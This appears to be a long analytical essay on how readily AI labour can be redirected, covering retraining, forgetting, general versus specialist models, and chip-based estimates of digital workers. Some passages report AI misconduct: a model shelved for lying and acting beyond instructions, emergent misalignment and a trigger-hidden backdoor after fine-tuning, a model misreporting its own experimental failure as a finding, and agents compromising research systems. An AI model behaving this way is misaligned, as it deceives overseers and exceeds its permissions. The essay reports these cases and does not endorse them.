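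An owner may not have to repeat all of the training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on that index, against 149 for o3. The exact numbers don't mean much, because Anthropic ran the tests with varying settings and the two companies measure loss on different text. Still, the second stage can evidently add a lot of ability without any improvement in the first.

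More chips can't always make retraining faster. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, because the software has to score one batch of attempts and adjust the weights before the next batch begins. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A thousand rounds of tasks that long would take about 28 days, however many chips the owner had. Developers can shorten this by starting one round before the last has finished, but some attempts then come from slightly outdated weights.

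The new model may still fail its safety tests, because the second stage of training shapes a model's conduct as well as its skills. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help. But on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) attributes the decision to what the company considered high levels of deception, and to the model's willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

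A less careful owner could have used the model anyway, but these faults would make it unsuitable for redeployment, because an owner can't safely move a model to unfamiliar tasks if it misreports what it has done. The setback was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Few owners could abandon one model and have another ready within two months.

### Why new training can erase old skills

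A model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training on legal work changes those weights to reduce errors in contracts, but the training software doesn't check whether the changes make the model worse at chemistry. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability *catastrophic forgetting* and have known about it in neural networks since the 1980s.

How much a model forgets depends partly on the training method. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce examples written by someone else, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with seven billion weights on picking up a can. They repeated the training dozens of times with different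 settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Then they tested the models on older abilities, which for the language model included general knowledge, common sense and programming.

The old scores fell substantially after supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed after reinforcement learning. The drop was sharpest after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, where even a small gain in mathematics came with a large loss elsewhere.

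Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a task usually has many good solutions, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness with *KL divergence*, a way of comparing two sets of probabilities:

KL(*q*, *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives the answer *y*, *q*(*y*) is the probability after training, and the sum covers every possible answer. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0.

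In one experiment, a small neural network had to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives a 40% probability to "4", 20% to "8" and 40% to "9". Reinforcement learning rewards both "4" and "8", so it eliminates "9" and keeps the other two in their old proportion, at two-thirds and one-third. The divergence from the original network is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. If the examples in supervised fine-tuning always give "8", training pushes that answer towards 100%, where the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. Both networks are now always right, but the second has moved about three times as far from the original.

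The same network had also learned to sort pictures of clothing. Divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about the clothing. Among the language models, divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. These figures use the formula above with *p* and *q* swapped, while the mathematical argument about reinforcement learning uses the original version. This leaves a small gap in the theory, though both versions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment.

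A further test supports the explanation. For the digits, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct answers diverged least from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. An owner who writes training examples can therefore limit the damage by keeping them close to what the model would have produced itself. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, so a small change isn't necessarily safe.

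Another research group had suggested that models forget less under reinforcement learning because they also learn from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training a model on the chemistry questions with four methods. The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own attempts, and learning from wrong answers too made little difference.

Correct examples can still cause forgetting, according to *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026). Suppose a model sorts customer letters into praise and complaints, and can label a complaint either "bad" or "negative". If the training examples always use "bad" for complaints, the model has to learn to prefer that word as well as to tell the two kinds of letter apart. Learning the preference can shift the line between praise and complaints, so the model starts to misjudge letters it used to get right. The paper proves this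 only for a very simple model that gives one-token answers, but real examples contain many such habits of style.

Owners can't always use reinforcement learning, because it needs some successes to reward, as Tan and colleagues found with their secret codes. When a task is wholly unfamiliar, the owner has to begin with the method that causes more forgetting. This is a counterpart to the human pivot penalty, because a model loses more of its existing ability when the new task is further from what it knows.

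It is less clear whether the largest models forget as much. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models and more pretraining data reduced forgetting, but say the link between forgetting and divergence is untested at the scale of the leading models. A model with ten times as many weights may have room for new skills without disturbing old ones. Repeating the training dozens of times to find out may be too expensive for all but a few companies.

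A model retrained for legal work may lose its ability to do chemistry, but its owner can keep the original file and use that for chemistry. An employer can't do this with a retrained worker. But keeping both versions leaves the owner with two models to store, test and load onto chips, and their instances are no longer interchangeable. A job that needs both law and chemistry, such as a patent application, has to pass between them.

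### Changes in conduct outside the training subject

Retraining can also change how a model behaves on subjects absent from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) showed this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

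Although it had been fine-tuned only on bad code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, and some of these answers said AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The eight questions tended to bring out the problem, but on a broader set chosen in advance the rate was still about 6%.

The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same code, but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model behaved almost normally. A plausible explanation is that the first model learned a general lesson from its examples, roughly that it was the kind of assistant that harms the people it works for, and applied it everywhere.

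In a third version, the examples contained insecure code only when a specific marker appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers when the marker was present but almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would probably have passed the model.

The group published an extended version of the work in *Nature* in January 2026. The share of misaligned answers rose to about half with GPT-4.1, a more capable model. This is some evidence that more capable models are no better at confining a narrow lesson to the task it was taught on.

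The researchers deliberately designed the data in these experiments to be bad. An owner who trains a model on a few thousand honest tax returns has much less to fear. But real company records may contain misleading sales letters or concealed mistakes, and nobody reads all of them before training. So an owner who retrains a model for one narrow job should test its conduct on everything else it will do, because every copy will have any fault the tests miss.

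### Specialists and generalists

Another way to get good work in a difficult field is to build a model for that field alone. Forgetting doesn't matter, because the model isn't used for anything else. It can also be much smaller than a general model and so cheaper to run. But its owner can't redirect it to other work. RFdiffusion, a system that designs the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, can't draft a contract, and no instruction or adapter will change that. If demand for new proteins collapses, the owner can use the chips for other work but will need a different model to run on them.

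A general model is worth having in such fields only if it performs nearly as well as the specialists. Protein design is a good test because specialised systems have dominated it and an ordinary chatbot has no obvious reason to be good at it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

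凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19% that RFdiffusion achieved in its original paper, though the comparison is rough because the targets and methods differed. GPT-6.2 also had help from specialised models, which worked out the amino acid sequence for each shape and chose which designs to make. Its successes were uneven across targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that, of the 35 proteins that bound, 18 were for a single target and only one was for the hardest.

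The model did better in a second experiment, in which it redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies. Of the 182 new versions, 128 (70%) bound to the target. This task is probably easier, because the model starts from the structure of an existing antibody.

In tests on a computer, OpenAI's models often beat the specialists:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
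| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

These results are impressive for general-purpose models, but they come from OpenAI, which makes the models and acknowledges that a model may have memorised some of the test material during training. On the first task in the table, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, and only the internal model beat RFdiffusion. The models were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task that made AlphaFold famous. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so a specialised system built today with the same resources as GPT-6 might easily outperform the general models, though nobody has much reason to build one if a general model is nearly as good.

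The first laboratory experiment suggests that owners may not have to choose between general and specialised models. GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, and specialised models did the parts of the work they were better at. A general model that can operate specialised systems as tools is more versatile than either alone, and its owner can still switch it to other work afterwards. But this depends on somebody having built the tools. An owner who moves such a model from protein design to restoring old paintings may find no equivalent of RFdiffusion.

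General models are also improving at specialised work without anyone retraining them for a particular field. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57 on ranking how mutations affect a protein's stability. The next general model may overtake a specialist model that took its owner a year to build.

### How evenly general models perform

A fair counterpart to the human pivot penalty would compare a general model with human specialists in each field. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes fairly close. It gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields and measures how often their work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered.

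When the benchmark was introduced, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. Much of the failed work was below a professional standard, and a good deal was incomplete or in an unusable form. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. If the projects were the same, the best result rose from 6 projects to about 99 in thirteen months.

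Models with very different strengths could average about 41.3%. One might succeed at about 41% of the projects in every field. Another might succeed at 90% in ten fields and 4% in the other thirteen, which gives almost the same average. The second model is more useful to someone who wants to redirect labour, as long as they know which fields it is good at.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work give a better idea of where the weaknesses are. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The work on every task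 would have needed revision or rejection if a person had handed it in.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's usual style, it included far too much information, even though it had many examples to follow. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

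The second mistake is more worrying than the first for an owner who wants to move AI labour into a new field. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but it takes someone who understands the experiment to notice that a finding is an accident of the set-up, and an owner new to the field has few such people.

Hong and colleagues left out one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, so the 65% slightly understates what the models could do. Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although those two were at the top of its general index of AI ability. The evidence comes from one organisation and a small number of tasks, and the staff were judging candidates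 for their own jobs. But they also knew exactly what the work required, unlike the makers of most tests.

The unevenness shows up most clearly in the results of a single model. The first three figures here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model:

| What GPT-6 Astra had to do | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercises (ExploitBench) | 100% | OpenAI |
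| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | 99.9% | OpenAI |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 98% | OpenAI |
| Tasks on an ordinary computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Epoch's office work, share of requirements met | 65% | Hong and colleagues |
| Freelance projects, share done to a professional standard | about 21% | Anthropic |

The tests differ in difficulty and in how they award marks, so the scores don't show that the model is five times better at mathematics than at freelance work. Epoch gives credit for each requirement, whereas the Remote Labor Index gives credit only for a whole project. If a project has ten requirements and the model meets each one independently with probability *p*, it completes the project with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>. At 65% per requirement, it would complete only 1.3% of projects, compared with 2.5% at 69% and 41% at about 92%.

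Real requirements aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a moderate improvement in each part of a job can produce a very large increase in the number of jobs completed. Similarly, a model that is slightly worse at each part of legal work than at each part of programming may be able to finish most programs alone but hardly any legal cases. The owner then has to pay lawyers to repair its work, and the supply of lawyers limits how much legal work is worth giving the model.

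Even so, the order of the tasks in the table is probably not a coincidence. The model did best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these are the tasks for which developers can most easily create practice versions with reliable scores. If that is the main cause, a general model will probably do worse in fields where quality is a matter of judgment or takes years to become clear. Retraining is also hardest in those fields, so an owner can't add the missing ability just by buying more chips.

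People are also uneven, and much more so across such a wide range of work. A very good translator might complete nearly all the translation projects in the Remote Labor Index and almost none in architecture or animation. No freelancer could match Fable 5.2's 41.3% across 23 fields, and the model doesn't need months of study before each one. By this measure, it is already more versatile than any individual. It compares much less well with a workforce. A team of 23 freelancers, one from each field, would by definition set the standard, and Fable 5.2 still misses that standard on more than half of the projects.

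For many owners, the cheapest way into an unfamiliar field may be to wait for the next general model. Fable 5.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra and completed roughly twice as large a share of the freelance projects. Most owners could not improve a model that quickly by retraining it themselves, but if they wait, they have no say over which fields the next developer improves.

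## How many copies the available chips can run

Since copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, the size of an AI workforce depends on how much computing power the owner can spare and how much each copy uses. Researchers have tried to measure this size in *digital workers*. One digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches what one person produces in a working day, on tasks the AI can do.

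### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day by the number that would match a person's day of work.

Epoch AI measures chips in multiples of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. It put OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assumed that 480,000 of them were running models for users, while the rest did training and research. Chips rarely reach their top speed when running language models, so Epoch AI assumed they managed 5% to 30% of it. That gave about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token:

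10<sup>25</sup> / (6 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 17 trillion tokens a day

10<sup>25</sup> / (1 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 100 trillion tokens a day

Usage figures pointed to the lower end. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day. Customers who connect their own software to the models might add a quarter more, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated about 19 trillion.

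A person's working day is harder to convert into tokens. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million digital workers, but only if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used tests by METR, a research group that compares AI systems with people on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

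Combining both conversions, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, while 400,000 is about a fifth of that staff. The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so quoting 7 million alone leaves out how uncertain the estimate is.

Other researchers have divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than 7 million. The token method seems the better guide to existing models because it starts from what a model used on real tasks. But those tasks were all in software, where models are unusually strong.

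The number of digital workers the chips can run also depends on the task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than the estimate based on human thinking speed would imply, so the same chips amount to a larger workforce of translators. In a field where the model needs ten times as many tokens as it does for programming, they amount to a tenth as many workers, and in one where it always fails, they amount to none. An owner who moves "7 million digital workers" from software to another field therefore can't assume they will be equivalent to 7 million workers there.

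### Larger estimates for 2026 and 2027

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI alone. It assumes that each one writes 100 tokens per second, or 57.6 million in a 160-hour month and 2.9 million per working day. The daily figure is well within the range Epoch AI took from METR's tests, so the two estimates probably differ mainly in how many tokens the chips can produce.

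Li and Bye (2026) reach a much larger figure in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They estimated how many AI chips the industry could make from 2025 to 2027, given the expected supply of *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside each chip's processor. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once. With the best current models, agents running day and night would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

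An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job, so the estimate implies about 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion workers.

These totals assume that every chip runs agents, although many will be used to train models or choose advertisements. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye suppose that a fifth of the computing is used for paid work. At that share, the top-tier agents would match 28 to 140 million employees. Delays in building data centres could lower the number further.

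Hours are also a poor measure of work. An agent that spends all night failing to repair a program runs for as many hours as one that succeeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked there. The organisation didn't necessarily produce four times as much research. In over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

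### Why memory limits the number of copies

A chip's memory speed can limit it long before its arithmetic speed does. The estimates so far don't account for this because they treat computing power as a single quantity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights and roughly the ability of GPT-5, running on racks that each join 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

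A model answers a request in two stages. During *prefill*, the chips process all the tokens in the context together to build the KV cache, which keeps them busy with arithmetic. During *decode*, they generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the KV cache of every active instance, so they spend much of their time waiting for data.

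Running many instances in one batch reduces the waiting, because they share each fetch of the weights. Kimi's weights take up 500 gigabytes, which a rack can fetch in 0.87 milliseconds. Each instance with an 8,000-token context adds only about 0.28 gigabytes of KV cache. For *B* requests, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, the rack needs roughly:

arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds

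fetching data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

The software can read the next batch's contexts while it writes the current batch's answers. Each batch then takes as long as the slower of these two steps.

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Rack's output, tokens per second | Output per request, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
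| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Going from one instance to a hundred adds only 6% to the time, so an extra copy on a half-empty rack barely slows the others. Once the rack is full, beyond 869 instances, arithmetic speed limits total output, and each new instance reduces the others' combined output by as much as it produces.

Real racks are slower than this. After comparing its model with measurements and including a technique for generating several tokens per step, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 tokens per second per rack for this kind of request. It then scaled that estimate to the 3.4 million Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Together, these chips could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

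Inputs sixteen times as long cut the output to a fortieth, mainly because the model compares each token in its context with all the earlier ones. When the context grows sixteenfold, the arithmetic for those comparisons grows about 256-fold.

Because Kimi K2.6 is about as able as GPT-5, the range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day gives a rough idea of what this means for digital workers:

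| Length of input | Output of all Blackwell chips, tokens per second | Digital workers at 8 million tokens a day | Digital workers at 0.8 million tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 million | 54 million |

The chips and the model are the same in every row. An owner who moves them from short questions to work that involves long documents could lose most of the copies, even with every chip still running.

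The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI's model assumes that the chips read each context from the beginning, but servers cache most of an agent's context between steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that more than 95% of agents' input now comes from the cache. They also say that long-running agent work dominates the traffic on commercial AI servers, so the longer inputs are more relevant.

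Caching reduces computation but uses memory. Kimi's cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, sixteen times as much as for 8,000, and the chips have to read all of it at every generation step. The cache also has to be stored while the agent waits for a program to finish. A rack of the older Blackwell chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the model's weights and fewer than 3,000 caches of this size.

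Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that pressure on memory is growing. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already read.

### Longer reasoning, fewer copies

Recent models often do better when they write out more reasoning before answering. The extra reasoning takes more computing per task, so the same chips complete fewer tasks.

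*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research centre GovAI, considers the idea that a developer could use its training chips to run millions of copies once training ends. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing as expected, the chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. The total work done per day is the same in both cases.

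Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train a human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If each copy did a hundred times as much reasoning, the figure would be about three million. That is still a very large workforce, but an owner could no longer assign a copy to every task that might benefit.

This is the other side of the trade-off that Erdil and Besiroglu relied on, in which a developer uses less computing to train a model and more to run it. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much computing per task can improve results as much as three to ten times as much pretraining, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. A developer that makes this trade gets a capable model sooner but can run fewer copies of it. The first systems to match people at a given job might cost more per hour than those people.

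Longer reasoning could reduce the number of copies more than proportionally. If a model keeps its reasoning in its context, the KV cache grows and the chips generate each token more slowly. Developers can limit the slowdown by deleting old reasoning, but they risk deleting something the model needs later.

Owners can choose how long a model reasons about each task, a choice that employers lack with people. Ord points out that owners can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question, while a larger model costs more to run on everything. The same chips can handle a thousand easy requests in the morning and one very difficult request in the afternoon. Extra reasoning helps most in fields where solutions are easy to check or tasks take many steps.

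### Whether tokens will be scarce

The supply of chips limits AI work only if people want more of it than the chips can do. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year.

The supply figure may be too low for agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The growth rates differ because Li uses a new way of rating chips, based partly on memory and on communication between chips (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li 2026). Newer chips have evidently improved more in those respects than in arithmetic.

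The demand figure is less reliable. It comes mainly from token counts at Google and across all AI providers, both of which grew about tenfold in a year. But these counts treat a token from a small, cheap model the same as one from a large model, and lower prices for some models probably caused part of the growth.

Epoch AI also estimated that if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple can, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips could supply even the higher figure with short or medium inputs, but would fall far short with 128,000-token inputs.

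If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.9-fold each year, and chips that could meet five times current demand would be fully used in about a year and a half. At Li's faster rate of supply growth, this would take about two years. Neither trend is likely to hold that steadily, since a shortage would raise prices and push some users towards smaller models.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reported that the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% that year. Anthropic had also lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times.

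Li and Bye see the opposite risk, that many agents could have nothing to do unless AI companies' revenue grows faster or prices fall. If a fifth of the new chips did paid work at October 2026 prices, the companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, but their current growth would bring them to only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, extends the model of Ide and Talamàs to explain when that would happen. Suppose that AI solves a problem with probability *z*<sub>AI</sub> and that each solved problem is worth 1. Before AI can attempt it, somebody has to turn a messy need into a clear task, supply the data and arrange for someone to check the result. Garicano calls this the packaging cost, *C*. If *C* is less than *z*<sub>AI</sub>, firms keep creating tasks until the chips are all in use, and the rent on computing is:

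*r* = *z*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*

If *z*<sub>AI</sub> is 0.85 and packaging costs 0.3, computing earns a rent of 0.55 per problem. If packaging costs 0.9, firms stop creating tasks, so some chips stand idle and the rent falls to zero.

Packaging costs are probably highest in a field new to the owner, who has no written procedures, sorted data or experienced checkers for it. Idle chips are free to redirect, but in this model they are idle because nobody has found it worthwhile to prepare more work for them.

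### What a chip could have earned elsewhere

A chip used for one task is unavailable for another, so moving a busy chip to new work has an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use, which can be far higher than the chip's price. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X* puts the cost of one recent AI chip at about $1.50 to $2.10 an hour. An owner who can rent as many chips as it wants at that price gives up only about $2 an hour by moving one to different work, because it can rent a replacement. If there are none to rent, the owner loses the value of the old work.

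Suppose a chip can produce $60 worth of computer code in an hour, or $20 worth of catalogue entries for a museum. If the chip costs $2 an hour, the entries look profitable. But if all the owner's chips are busy writing code, each hour of cataloguing means giving up $60 worth of code, so it is cheaper to hire a person who would write the same entries for $15.

Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, uses this reasoning to argue that people could keep some work even if AI were cheaper at every task. The reasoning applies equally to redirecting AI. A model that is able to switch to a new field may stay in its current one because the chips are worth more there.

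OpenAI's 7 million digital workers were also already in use. Their 19 trillion tokens a day were mostly answers to ChatGPT users, so OpenAI could have moved them to another project only by turning users away. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* puts OpenAI's annual revenue at about $25 billion in early 2026. That is about $3,600 a year per digital worker, which would be a remarkably low price for a worker. But across Epoch AI's interval for the number of workers, the figure ranges from about $80 to more than $60,000.

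The average also covers users who bring in very different amounts of revenue. OpenAI could first redirect chips from use that earns nothing, such as some of its free use, though some free users might have become paying customers. The cost would rise as it took chips from serving businesses that pay well and could move to a competitor.

The supply of spare chips also varies with the time of day. Companies that serve the public keep extra chips for busy periods, and the estimate of 6.8 million digital employees assumes that cloud services use only half of their capacity on average. Redirecting chips that would otherwise be idle at four in the morning costs little more than their electricity. Anthropic has encouraged customers to shift work to quieter times. An owner can get much of a project's AI labour cheaply if the work can wait for those hours, but not if it needs the whole workforce at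 noon.

### How quickly chips have changed jobs

In August 2026, OpenAI unintentionally provided a good test of whether chips can be switched between models. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

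These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of those chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive. Few employers could move about a quarter of their staff to other work in a week.

The change was fairly small, though. The chips moved from one model to another within the same kind of research, and OpenAI's engineers already had other experiments to run. The company didn't measure how valuable the replacement experiments were. Researchers could presumably have run them before the restrictions but had preferred to use the chips for Astra, so OpenAI probably lost something even though the chips stayed in use.

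An earlier incident shows how software can limit the use of available chips. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the new restrictions, because they had no approved way to run it on the same chips.

Larger shifts between products and research take longer to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, and the rest to serve users. OpenAI may not have taken any chips away from research, because its total computing quadrupled and it could have assigned most of the new chips to serving users.

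Outside estimates suggest that in mid-2025 Meta split its chips roughly evenly between advanced AI and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta made advanced AI a priority later that year, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that advanced AI then got a larger share, though Meta's main business still needs a great many chips.

### Chips that suit one job better than another

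Large pretraining runs need many chips close together, with fast connections to combine their results. Ord points out that running a finished model doesn't require this, because separate groups of chips can each serve their own users. An owner can therefore divide a training centre among thousands of instances fairly easily, but would struggle to combine small sites in several countries into one large training run.

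The chips also differ. Epoch AI's data on chip production show that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers not to expect good "out-of-the-box" performance when they move a model from the chip it was trained on to a different one. Developers often design a model around particular hardware, and engineers may have to rewrite parts of the software before the model runs well on other chips. They can do this work once for each type of chip, so a large owner can use the result for many thousands of copies.

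Even with the right software, a chip that is excellent for one job may be mediocre for another. For example, a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory would suit prefill better than decode. An owner with several kinds of chip can assign each to the work it does best, but if the work later changes, the owner may have too many of one kind and too few of another.

The location of chips can also restrict which ones an owner can use. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A hospital or defence ministry that must keep its data in its own country can't use an idle chip abroad, however cheap it is. Distance alone is rarely a problem for an agent that works for hours, because text crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second.

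### Getting more chips

Control over chips is also more complicated than ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of those they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own enormous numbers, but their AI laboratories have to share them with other parts of the business. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 include rented chips and cover research, training and serving users:

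| Developer | Computing in use, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If half of OpenAI's chips were serving users, that was about 870,000 chips, up from 480,000 in the October estimate. If the other assumptions still held, its digital workforce would have grown from 7 million to nearly 13 million within months. Much of an AI workforce's flexibility comes from this growth, because an owner can give new chips to a new project without taking any from an old one.

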